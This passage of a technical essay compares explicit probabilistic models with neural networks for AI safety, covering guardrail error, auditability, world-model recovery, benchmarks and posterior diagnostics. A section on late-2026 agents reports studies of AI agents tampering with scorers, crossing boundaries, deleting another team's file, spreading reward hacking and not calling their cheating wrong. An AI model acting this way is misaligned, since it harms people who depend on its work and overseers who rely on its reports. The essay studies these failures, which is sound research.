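The assumption also measures error as a difference between probabilities, but LawZero's guardrail compares log-odds. Suppose releasing an answer raises the true posterior probability of harm from one in a million to one in 1,000, but the Predictor gives one in a million in both cases. Its error is less than 0.001. The true rise in log-odds is 6.9, but the guardrail calculates zero and releases the answer. Convergence protects against this only once the tolerance is well below the probabilities of harm.

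The other reply in the safety case is to add a margin. If the limit on risk is 1% and the estimate is probably within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior, the system should act only when the estimate is below 0.7%. This is sound if engineers know the size of the error. With the mopped corridors, the factorized estimate is 2.3 points too low, and a margin that wide exceeds the limit, so the robot could never cross at speed. If the limit is one in a million, a margin leaves room to act only when the error is smaller than that. Engineers can measure the error in models small enough to solve exactly, but they would have to assume that it stays similar in larger ones.

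### Better samplers or plain ensembles

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling is now practical for neural networks. They say sampling used to take 10 or 100 times longer than ordinary training, but now takes about as long once that training has found a good starting point for each chain. They cite a test on an image classifier with 11 million weights, where sampling reached 91% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ensemble of ordinary networks, and gave better probabilities.

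They concede that no one can guarantee convergence for large networks with realistic computing budgets. Many fast samplers also leave out the accept-or-reject step, which is part of what makes MCMC exact in the long run. Sommer and Rügamer reply that too few samples and poor starting points usually cause larger errors. They may be right, but the theorem that depends on that step doesn't apply to a system that omits it. Because every sample is a separate network, making predictions can also take up to 1,000 times the computing resources of using one network, even with parallel computing.

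Some critics of Bengio's agenda think this effort is unnecessary. They argue that training several ordinary networks from different random starts amounts to drawing a few samples from the posterior, so an ensemble should work about as well. There is fairly good evidence for this when it comes to average performance. Izmailov and colleagues found that an ensemble's predictions were closer to those of their near-exact posterior than a standard variational fit's predictions were.

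A more recent test used naturally occurring shifts instead of artificial corruption. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared how well nine approximate methods recognized sleep stages in rodents. They trained on normal mice and tested on five datasets from other laboratories, mice with a different genotype, and rats. Methods that combined ten separately trained networks did best overall. A plain ensemble raised the accuracy score on the shifted data from 76 to 82 with one network design and from 77 to 80 with another.

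The factorized variational fit gave worse probabilities than a single ordinary network on familiar data but better ones on the shifted data. Applying Bayesian inference only to the network's last layer made no visible difference. Most of the methods gave uncertainty estimates that were better for spotting recordings from unfamiliar sources, but none consistently improved predictions of where human experts would disagree.

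Sommer and Rügamer object that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. In one of their examples, a small regression problem, matching a single chain of samples took 35 ordinary networks. Both sides mostly compare average scores, which are weak evidence about rare harm. If hypotheses with 1% of the posterior predict a disaster, ten independent samples have a 90% chance of including none of them. An ensemble of ten networks would miss them just as often even if it sampled the posterior perfectly.

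With an explicit model, engineers can test a dangerous hypothesis without waiting for it to turn up in a sample. They multiply its prior by its likelihood and compare the result with that of any rival. If "oil" scores a thousandth as much as "dry", its posterior probability is at most one in 1,000, whatever the other hypotheses are, and nobody has to compute the total over all of them. This works only when the likelihoods are easy to calculate. The bounds for different dangers also add up, so the combined bound for a long list of improbable dangers may be too high to be useful. But each is a true upper bound under the model, which neither an ensemble of ordinary networks nor a factorized fit provides.

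## Are explicit models easier to audit than neural networks?

Engineers can bound the probability of an oily floor in this way only because the model has an entry for "oil", which a neural network wouldn't have. Supporters of active inference claim more broadly that an explicit model lets people see why a system acted as it did.

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at VERSES, argue in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that the factors in a generative model are "explicitly labeled", so a reader can see from the model's structure what each one contributes. They propose an architecture in which a higher level of the model takes a lower level's conclusions as data, so the system draws inferences about its own reasoning. An interface, possibly a large language model, would then describe the system's beliefs in ordinary language. They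 report no working version, but cite an earlier simulation of an agent that reports its emotional states as a proof of concept.

VERSES's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, a statement that followed the company's open letter to OpenAI in December 2023, claims that large systems can be interpretable. The company would build them from smaller models that people already understand, so that for each one "we can always interpret its contribution to global belief updates". The statement describes much of the work as still in progress and doesn't include an example of an audit.

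Wen (2025) later disputed part of this in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*. Active inference agents usually store their beliefs and preferences as tables of numbers, and Wen considers the preference tables no more transparent than neural network weights once the environment is complex. Wen proposes writing the beliefs, preferences and predictions as English sentences that a language model would reason with and a supervisor could read and edit. Wen calls the work conceptual, and the paper proposes experiments on a set of visual puzzles but reports none.

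### Auditing three lines

The delivery robot's model of crossing a floor at speed fits into a three-line probabilistic program:

```
wet    = flip(0.1)
glossy = flip(0.8 if wet else 0.1)
crash  = flip(0.05 if wet else 0.001)
```

Each "flip" is a coin toss that comes out true with the stated probability. An auditor can start by reading the assumptions. The first line makes a wet floor equally likely at every hour, but the auditor knows that cleaners mop early in the morning. The building manager confirms that 60% of the floors are wet between seven and eight.

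The auditor can then query the model. After a matte reading, the program gives a 2.4% probability that the floor is wet and a 0.2% risk of a collision, so the robot crosses at speed. If the auditor changes the prior probability of a wet floor to 0.6, the same reading gives a 25% probability of a wet floor and a 1.3% risk of a collision, which is above the engineers' limit of 1%. The auditor can trace almost all of that risk to wet floors, so the engineers need to correct the prior for early mornings and can leave the dry-floor collision rate alone.

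Suppose the engineers also measured both collision rates with an empty robot. A 30-kilogram parcel makes the robot harder to stop and raises the collision rate on a wet floor from 5% to 40%. The risk after a matte reading is then 1.1% even at ordinary hours, but the program still gives 0.2%. The auditor can read every line and run every query without discovering the error, because the program doesn't include weight.

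People seem to be poor at noticing such gaps. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) found that people were largely insensitive to what was missing from a diagram of the ways a system could fail.

A policy network has no first line for an auditor to question. But testing the network on real floors, in the early morning and with heavy parcels, could reveal both problems. Reading the explicit model reveals one of them with much less work.

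### Models too large to read

Reading a model with a million entries would take about eight years of full-time work at one minute per entry. A model stored as a table can easily be larger than that. If engineers divide a building into 1,000 positions and allow a robot 10 actions, the table needs a probability for every combination of starting position, action and next position, which is 1,000 × 10 × 1,000, or ten million, probabilities.

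VERSES proposes building large models from small ones. This makes each part readable, but the combination can fail even when every part passes its own audit. For example, one module may predict slipping accurately only at speeds up to one metre per second, while another plans routes at two metres per second. Neither module contains an error, so an auditor would have to compare their assumptions to find the problem.

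Writing a model as code can also shorten it. The rule "a move succeeds unless a wall is in the way" can replace most of the ten million entries. Language models can now write such rules, as they did for the robot in Curtis and colleagues' experiments. But a short rule can still be wrong, as was the neat formula that Murphy's system selected, so somebody has to test its predictions.

*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) builds tests of this kind into the process of writing the model. A language model edits a readable model made up of rules for action, memory and an account of how the environment works. The software selects edits by the task score, by answers to questions about the environment, and by executable checks of what happens when the state or the action changes. An agent can score well while misidentifying a hazard, so the score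 alone isn't enough. The delivery robot might follow the rule "slow down near the lift", which works as long as that is where the cleaners mop. A check that moves the wet patch would show that the rule doesn't depend on where the water is.

### What a label means

If the engineers rename "wet" as "x7", the program gives the same answers. The label is there for people, and only the numbers connect the variable to water. That connection is sound when people choose the numbers by measuring wet floors, but when software learns them, the variable can end up representing something other than wetness.

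Suppose the robot moves to a building with large windows, where sunlit floors look glossy and wet floors are rare. The software adjusts the numbers to fit the new gloss readings. Sunlight is now the hidden cause that best explains those readings, but the program still calls it "wet". Similarly, a variable called "harm" fitted to customer complaints may rise when customers are annoyed and stay low when someone is injured but doesn't complain.

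An auditor can check a variable in an explicit model against an independent measurement, for instance by comparing a "wet floor" variable with moisture meter readings from 200 floors. Researchers use a similar test to find out what a unit inside a neural network responds to. With an explicit model, the auditor can use the variable's name to decide what to test, but may also trust a familiar name without testing it.

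Writing the model in English doesn't solve this, because the effect of the sentences depends on how the language model uses them, which depends on its weights. Wen warns that systems trained to follow written principles may learn to produce "safe-sounding" answers unconnected to their behaviour. Wen also lists the transparency of natural language among the assumptions that might fail in Wen's own framework.

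### Different models that fit the same data

The data may also not determine which learned model is right, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose the robot takes two gloss readings on every floor, and nobody records which floors were wet. The two models in the table then fit the readings equally well, however many floors the robot measures. The collision rates come from separate tests and are the same in both models.

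| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Floors that are wet | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a wet floor looks glossy | 80% | 59% |
| Chance that a dry floor looks glossy | 10% | 6.5% |
| Floors with two glossy readings | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Floors with exactly one glossy reading | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Risk at speed before any reading | 0.59% | 1.08% |

The robot may cross at speed before taking a reading under the first model but not under the second. An auditor who sees only the first model will find nothing in it that conflicts with the data. A system that kept both models in its posterior would at least reveal the disagreement, but many learning methods return a single best fit.

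A third reading on each floor would separate the two models. Even then, the data would fit equally well with the labels swapped, so that 90% of floors were "wet" and wet floors rarely looked glossy. Somebody has to inspect at least a few floors to find out which group is wet.

### Is this the model that chooses the action?

In the three-line program, an auditor reads the same risk number that the guardrail compares with the limit. The explanation is therefore faithful, meaning it describes the calculation that produced the decision. This is an advantage over neural networks, whose explanations are often approximations fitted afterwards.

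An explicit model is easier to audit only while the system chooses its actions directly from that model. If an amortized network supplies the posterior, its output may not match the model the auditor reads. If engineers use the model to train a robot's policy and then install only the policy, the robot no longer uses the model. An auditor can test whether the model still determines the robot's actions by changing the prior for a wet floor and checking that the robot's speed changes as the model predicts.

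A system that explains itself in words needs the same scrutiny. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, Parr and Pezzulo (2021) simulated an active inference agent in a T-shaped maze. The reward was in the left or right arm, and a cue in the third arm showed which. The agent went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right, and collected it. When asked about each move, the agent correctly answered that it had first explored the cue location, not knowing where the reward was, and had then gone right, knowing the reward was there.

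Parr and Pezzulo then asked the agent to explain moves in the maze that it had never made. Its first answer was incoherent. It reported that it had not known where the reward was but had gone straight to the left arm to find it. The agent treated this answer as new evidence, and its second answer, that it had guessed where the reward was and guessed wrong, was consistent but false.

The false story was possible because the agent infers the reasons for its actions from what it believes it did. Parr and Pezzulo argue that people's insight into their own behaviour works similarly. In a simulation this small, an auditor could ignore the story and look at the agent's underlying beliefs, which showed that it was uncertain what it had done. Users of the interface that Albarracin and colleagues propose would see only the words, and a language model could make a mistaken account more fluent.

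### What people notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments on whether people catch a readable model's mistakes. In these experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

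People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed good predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box.

One case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom but did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

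Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the visible formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The results suggest that auditors should write down what they expect before they open the model, and that software should flag unusual cases.

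The participants were members of the public who judged one apartment at a time for a few dollars. Unlike the robot's auditor, they couldn't change a weight and run the formula again. The experiments therefore give little information about what a trained auditor could find in a week. But they refute the idea that people will notice a model's mistakes just because they can read the model.

Later studies had similar results, although they measured slightly different things. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. About half saw plots of how the weather and the time of day affected the model's forecast. The plots did not significantly change how often people chose to use the model or how accurate their predictions were, but people were more willing to use the model when they were allowed to adjust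 its forecasts. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) studied decision trees and logistic regression, two of the most readable kinds of model, and warns that people read more into an explanation than it specifies.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure with the help of AI. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the AI was biased and came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias. Most of that drop may have come from the bad advice, so the study is better evidence that the explanations failed to protect clinicians than that they made things worse.

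### Reading a world model from a neural network

Auditors can also learn something from a deep network. A common method is to train a probe, a small model that translates the network's internal activity into facts such as the positions of pieces on a game board. Researchers then alter that activity and check whether the network responds as if the board had changed. It can be hard to tell whether the network already represented those facts or the probe computed them.

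Another method changes the input instead. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (October 2026) studied an agent trained by trial and error in the game Crafter. Part of the agent is a network that estimates future reward. The researchers changed only one detail of a situation and recorded how the estimate changed. They conclude that after long training the network contains an implicit model of the game. This is the auditor's change-and-rerun test applied to a system with no labels, but it shows only the effects of the changes somebody thinks to try.

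The most general result needs no access to the network's internals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an auditor can recover a model of the environment from the choices of an agent that is competent at enough multi-step goals. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a certain floor n times and is told it can succeed in either of two ways. It can flash a green light and then slip at most k times, or flash a red light and then slip more than k times. A competent robot picks the colour that is more likely to succeed. The auditor repeats the test with different values of k. The value at which the robot changes colour, divided by n, estimates the probability of a slip.

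If P is the true probability, and the agent always achieves its goals with at least a share 1 − f of the best possible probability of success, then

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

The table shows the largest possible error when f is 0.1:

| True probability | Goals with 100 steps | Goals with 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.0032 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.0005 |

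For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the error in the estimate can be almost five times the probability itself when the agent is competent at goals with 100 steps. To guarantee an estimate within a tenth of the true value, the agent would have to be competent at goals with more than 200,000 steps. Rare events matter most to a safety auditor, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can meet their definition of competence without learning them.

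They tested a simplified procedure in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agent mastered longer goals. They see the procedure as a way to supply the world models that proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI need.

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception, because their choices contain no information about these probabilities. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) adds that an agent trained for a single reward does not contain full information about its world. The original theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything and never acts at random, but Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models,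 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and reduced the number of goals the agent has to master.

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that any less-than-perfect agent of a standard type fails badly on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore certifies one step of the environment at a time, such as what happens when the robot enters a particular corridor. The procedure takes the true probability of that step as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. An auditor can use this to check the agent against what the auditor already knows, but not to discover an unknown hazard.

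*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers a world model from an agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Different world models can produce identical estimates, so a single goal may not be enough to tell them apart. But with a simulated robot arm and four goals, the recovered model was accurate even for variables that the reward did not directly depend on. Agents that performed better also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

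These results weaken the argument that only an explicit system has a world model to inspect. But the recovered model has some of the same problems as a written one. An auditor asking about slipping must first list the possible states, and that list can also omit oil. The auditor must also know the agent's goal because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the same behaviour fits many combinations of model and goal. For example, a robot that slows down near the lift may predict a wet floor, or its training may have rewarded it for being quiet there.

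The larger difficulty is that the recovered model may not be one the agent uses. The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, but Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove the agent uses a model to plan. The procedure also recovers how the world really works, whereas an auditor trying to foresee accidents needs to know where the agent is mistaken. The same mathematics would recover the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if the agent's choices were nearly optimal according to that model. But nobody could confirm that they were nearly optimal from the choices alone, without already knowing the model.

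Repairs are also harder. If a model recovered from a policy network is wrong about how often floors are wet in the early morning, correcting the recovered model does not change the robot's behaviour. The engineers have to retrain the network and test it again, including on the floors it used to cross safely.

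## Have systems with explicit models behaved more reliably in tests?

An explicit model is easier to repair than a neural network, but that would matter little if explicit models failed more often. Few experiments compare the two kinds of system on the same task, and the best-known ones come from VERSES. They mostly measure sample efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to learn a task. A system that learns quickly may not be robust, meaning able to keep performing when conditions change. Safety depends on how much harm a system does, and even a robust system may hurt people while doing its task reliably.

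### AXIOM and ten small games

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) introduced an active inference agent that learns simple video games from the screen without a neural network. One part of its model groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. A third holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. The last part learns to predict the motion and reward from the player's action and the nearest object. When no existing entry explains an observation well, the agent adds a new one, and every 500 frames it tries to merge similar entries. AXIOM therefore has something like the "anything else" hypothesis for unfamiliar objects, although it has to learn from experience what a new object does.

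The developers tested AXIOM on ten games they had designed for the purpose, with single-coloured shapes and two to five possible actions. They compared it with BBF, a deep reinforcement learning agent without a world model, and DreamerV3, whose world model is a neural network. Each agent played for 10,000 steps, and they repeated every test with ten random seeds. The table shows the average total reward. Its last column is for a version of AXIOM without the curiosity term, the part of expected free energy that favours informative plans.

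| Game | What scores points | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Collisions (−1) | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Drive | Collisions (−1) | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Jump | Collisions (−1) | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |
| Cross | Collisions (−1), crossings (+1) | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Bounce | Gains and losses | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Explode | Gains and losses | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
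| Fruits | Gains and losses | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | Gains and losses | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | Gains and losses | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | Gains and losses | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three main agents in six games, though in Impact its lead over DreamerV3 was small compared with the variation between seeds. In Hunt, BBF needed 100,000 steps to reach the level AXIOM had reached in 10,000. These results are good evidence of sample efficiency on games of this kind. AXIOM also had at most 1.6 million parameters, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

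The evidence on harm is weaker. Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or beat both rivals in every game, but in their own results it scored below both in Cross and Drive. In Aviate, Drive and Jump, the only scoring event the developers describe is a collision, so the total score is minus the number of collisions. AXIOM tied for the fewest collisions in Aviate and Jump and had the most in Drive. All its clear wins came in games where a player can gain points.

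Curiosity explains part of this. Early in a game, the model predicts that a collision will be informative, so the agent collides several times to learn more. Removing the curiosity term raised the score in all four collision games. In Cross, however, the agent without curiosity scored −7 because it stopped trying to cross the road after its first few collisions. A delivery robot with the same curiosity might drive onto an unfamiliar floor to find out how slippery it is. By the last 1,000 steps, the term made little difference in most games, so it lowered scores mainly during learning. But a robot that learns on the job can injure people during that period.

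Heins and colleagues also tested robustness by changing the objects' colours or shapes halfway through a run, at step 5,000. New shapes hardly affected AXIOM's score. New colours often lowered it for a while, because AXIOM classified familiar objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. New shapes also had little effect on DreamerV3, but its score sometimes dropped temporarily after a colour change. Neither change seemed to affect BBF. Heins and colleagues suspect that BBF had not yet learned enough for the change to matter, and if so, its steady score is not evidence of robustness.

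The explicit model did allow a quick repair. The developers told AXIOM to ignore colour when identifying objects, which removed the performance drop in Explode. This change didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where some rewards and hazards have the same shape. The developers also had to know in advance that colour would be the unreliable feature.

None of these tests checked whether AXIOM's probabilities were calibrated. It uses factorized variational inference, the method that made the mopped corridors look far too safe, so its probabilities could be miscalibrated even when it scores well. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that people engineered the model's basic assumptions about objects, and that they have not tried AXIOM on the complex control tasks common in reinforcement learning. They have published the code and the games. An independent replication would be stronger evidence than these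 results, since AXIOM's developers designed the games and ran the rival agents.

### A household robot in simulation

VERSES's *Why Learn if You Can Infer* reports a test of active inference on longer tasks in Habitat, a simulator of realistic homes. A robot had to tidy a house, move groceries in and out of a fridge, or set a table, which included opening and closing a drawer and a fridge. The upper level of the robot's model chose steps such as "pick" and "place", and the lower level controlled its movements. Over 100 runs in different apartments, the active inference system succeeded more often on all three tasks than two systems trained by reinforcement learning. It also beat a classical planner on the two tasks the planner could attempt, even though the planner was given the room's exact geometry.

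VERSES's robot needed no training, but its engineers designed the model and tuned it over a few episodes per task. The stronger learned system had seven separate skills, each trained for 100 million steps. The comparison shows that human knowledge can replace much of the training data.

This test gives less information about what an explicit probabilistic model adds. The stronger learned system ran its skills in a fixed order and couldn't retry after dropping something, whereas VERSES's robot could. VERSES offers this as one possible reason for the gap. Engineers could add a retry rule to the learned system without giving it a world model, and the test doesn't show how much of the gap would then remain. VERSES reports only success rates, not collisions or damage.

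### Explicit models in established engineering

Engineers have used explicit probabilistic models in safety-critical work for decades. ACAS X, a system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its model covers a few quantities, including the difference in altitude, each aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two are closest. It assigns probabilities to the aircraft's possible movements and allows for pilots who respond late. Software assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert, then works backwards from the closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The aircraft then carries this advice in a table.

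The developers tested ACAS X in millions of simulated encounters based on radar records of real traffic, then in flight trials. In the simulations, it was safer than the older system, TCAS, and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. But TCAS follows handwritten rules, so this wasn't a comparison between an explicit model and deep learning. The explicit model also contained mistakes. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues worked out formally which advice was safe under stated assumptions, and found situations in which an early version of the ACAS X table gave different advice.

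Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate a version of the table for drones, because the networks needed far less memory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of these networks. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the example shows that a narrow task can make it possible to prove properties of a neural network too.

Robot navigation has a similar record. In 1997 a robot called RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn for six days, using Bayes' rule to estimate its position on a map. Its sensors could not detect some of the glass cases, so it used the map to avoid them. Wolfram Burgard and his colleagues reported that RHINO travelled almost 19 km and had six low-speed collisions. One happened because the position estimate was not accurate enough. The others came from hardware faults and from obstacles left off the map. Those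 obstacles were the same kind of omission as the oil missing from the delivery robot's list of floors.

A more serious failure occurred in April 2005, when NASA's DART spacecraft tried to approach a satellite without human control, used up its fuel early and hit the satellite. Its navigation software combined predictions with measurements from a GPS receiver and gave each a weight, much as a Bayesian filter does. NASA's investigators found that the receiver's velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The software's estimates drifted away from the measurements until it reset itself, but it restarted from the same faulty velocity and the estimates drifted again. The thrusters wasted fuel responding to the resulting errors.

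Tests before launch had missed the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly, as the spacecraft's designers had wrongly assumed the real one would. Wang and colleagues point out that the strength of evidence from a simulator depends on how independent the simulator is of the system under test.

ACAS X and RHINO worked in narrow domains where physics describes motion well, and their builders tested ACAS X against real traffic and RHINO in a real building. DART also had a narrow task and well-known physics, but its tests left out a fault in the real receiver. Narrow tasks, well-known physics and realistic tests would help almost any design, so the success of ACAS X and RHINO doesn't show that explicit probabilities were the main cause.

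### Deep learning agents in late 2026

Leading deep learning agents do much broader work, and they often break rules while doing it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

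| Agent | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the individual figures are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst agents is far too large to be due to chance, so how an explicit system compares with "deep learning" depends on which agent is used. An explicit system that cheated in 10% of runs would have a much higher rate than GPT-6.2 Astra but a much lower one than Grok 4.7.

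Greater capability doesn't explain the differences either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability rose. AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. Its figures are minimums because they come from an automated monitor that can miss cases.

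An agent's rate of cheating also changes with the conditions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and found that 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. Strict instructions reduced the overall rate in Kouremetis's tests from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

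Other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The result of one test therefore can't establish how reliable an agent is in general.

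There is less evidence on calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before the final stages of training, and much less closely afterwards. That model is long out of date, and confidence in exam answers differs from an agent's estimate of the harm it might do. AISI's results give more recent reason to doubt what agents report. When the models were asked about their attempts to cheat, fewer than half of their answers described the attempts as wrong.

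### What a fair comparison would need

These percentages can't be compared with AXIOM's scores. A player in Drive can only stay in its lane, move left or move right. AXIOM would have a cheating rate of zero there because the game offers no way to cheat, such as tampering with the scorer or deleting another team's files. AXIOM also couldn't take Gray Swan's test, because it can't do the work the test requires.

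A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same task and the same information about it, because extra information can change the ranking. When Heins and colleagues gave AXIOM the distance at which objects interact, which they had to tune for each game, its score in Drive rose from −49 to −22 and it moved from last place to first.

The two systems should also be equally capable, because a robot can reduce its collisions just by moving less. For the delivery robot, engineers could adjust the explicit system and the policy network until both delivered the same number of parcels per hour, then count collisions. Successes achieved by cheating must not count towards capability. The average model in Kouremetis's tests passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

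The engineers would then change the conditions, including in ways that the explicit model's authors had not listed, such as an oily floor. They would have to record harm separately from reward, since one total can hide many collisions behind many deliveries. No study described here meets all these conditions:

| Test | Explicit model against deep learning? | Equal capability? | Changed conditions? | Harm counted separately? |
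|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM's games | Yes | No | New colours and shapes | No, it is part of the score |
| VERSES's household robot | Yes | No | Different apartments | No |
| ACAS X simulations | No, against written rules | Not matched | Many kinds of encounter | Yes |
| The exploding bandit | No, every guardrail was explicit | Not matched | No | Yes |
| Cao and Bansal's robot arm | No, the world models were neural | Same recorded movements | Yes | Yes |

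The last two show that researchers can count harm in this way. In the missing experiment, they would count the harm from an explicit system and a deep network side by side.

People tend to cite results about one property as evidence for another. Da Costa and colleagues cite AXIOM's efficient learning in games as a sign that their approach is practical, and suggest that such advances "could be directly relevant to addressing AI alignment challenges". Efficient learning may well help an agent learn what people want, but the games didn't test that, and an agent can also learn a harmful strategy efficiently.

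The comparison would also require many crossings. If the explicit robot had a collision on 0.5% of crossings and the policy network on 1%, the engineers would need about 4,700 crossings with each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both rates were ten times lower, they would need about 47,000 with each.

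## Which diagnostics could support a safety claim, and what does each miss?

Until someone runs that comparison, a developer who claims an explicit system is safe has to rely mostly on tests of the system itself. Statisticians have developed tests for three kinds of fault: the software may compute the posterior wrongly, the model may fit the data badly, or the world may have changed since the engineers built the model. A system can pass every test for one fault and still have another.

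### Did the software compute the posterior correctly?

The standard check on Markov chain Monte Carlo is a number called R-hat. Engineers run several chains from widely separated starting points, and R-hat compares the spread of all the samples together with the spread inside each chain. If the chains have settled on the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1. Suppose four chains estimate how slippery a corridor is, each with a variance of 1, but three of them centre on 0 and the fourth on 2. The variance of the four averages is also 1, so the basic formula gives

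R-hat = √((1 + 1) / 1) ≈ 1.41

*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01, and an effective sample size (the number of independent samples that would carry the same information) above 400. An older R-hat limit of 1.1 was too lax. In each of 1,000 simulated sets of four chains, one chain had a third of the variance of the others, as it might if it had failed to explore the tails. The traditional R-hat stayed well below 1.1 every time, while the paper's improved version, which uses the samples' ranks, detected the problem.

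R-hat can only detect disagreement between chains, so it stays close to 1 if every chain gets stuck among the hypotheses about water. Chains can also pass without having sampled rare dangers. *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that checks each part of the distribution separately. It finds some faults that other versions miss, but the paper still calls the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

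*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) proposed the Pareto k diagnostic for variational inference. The software draws samples from the approximation and weights each one by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the approximation. If the approximation is too narrow, a few samples near its edges get very large weights, and k measures how heavy the tail of the weights' distribution is. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), averages that use these weights are reliable enough in practice when k is below about 0.7.

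In the earlier example of the two mopped corridors, k equals the correlation between the two floors. At a correlation of 0.9, the approximation fails the test, as it should. At 0.7 it is borderline, and at 0.5 it passes comfortably, even though it underestimates the true risk by more than half.

A low k means that the software can use the weights to correct the approximation, but the approximation itself may still be inaccurate. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) found a case where an approximation with a k of 0.40 was less accurate than one with a k of 0.55. The samples also come only from the approximation, so hypotheses missing from them have no effect on k.

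Simulation-based calibration (SBC) works for any method that produces posterior samples. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from the model with that value.
3. Run the inference software on the simulated data to get, say, 99 posterior samples.
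4. Count how many of the samples are below the true value.

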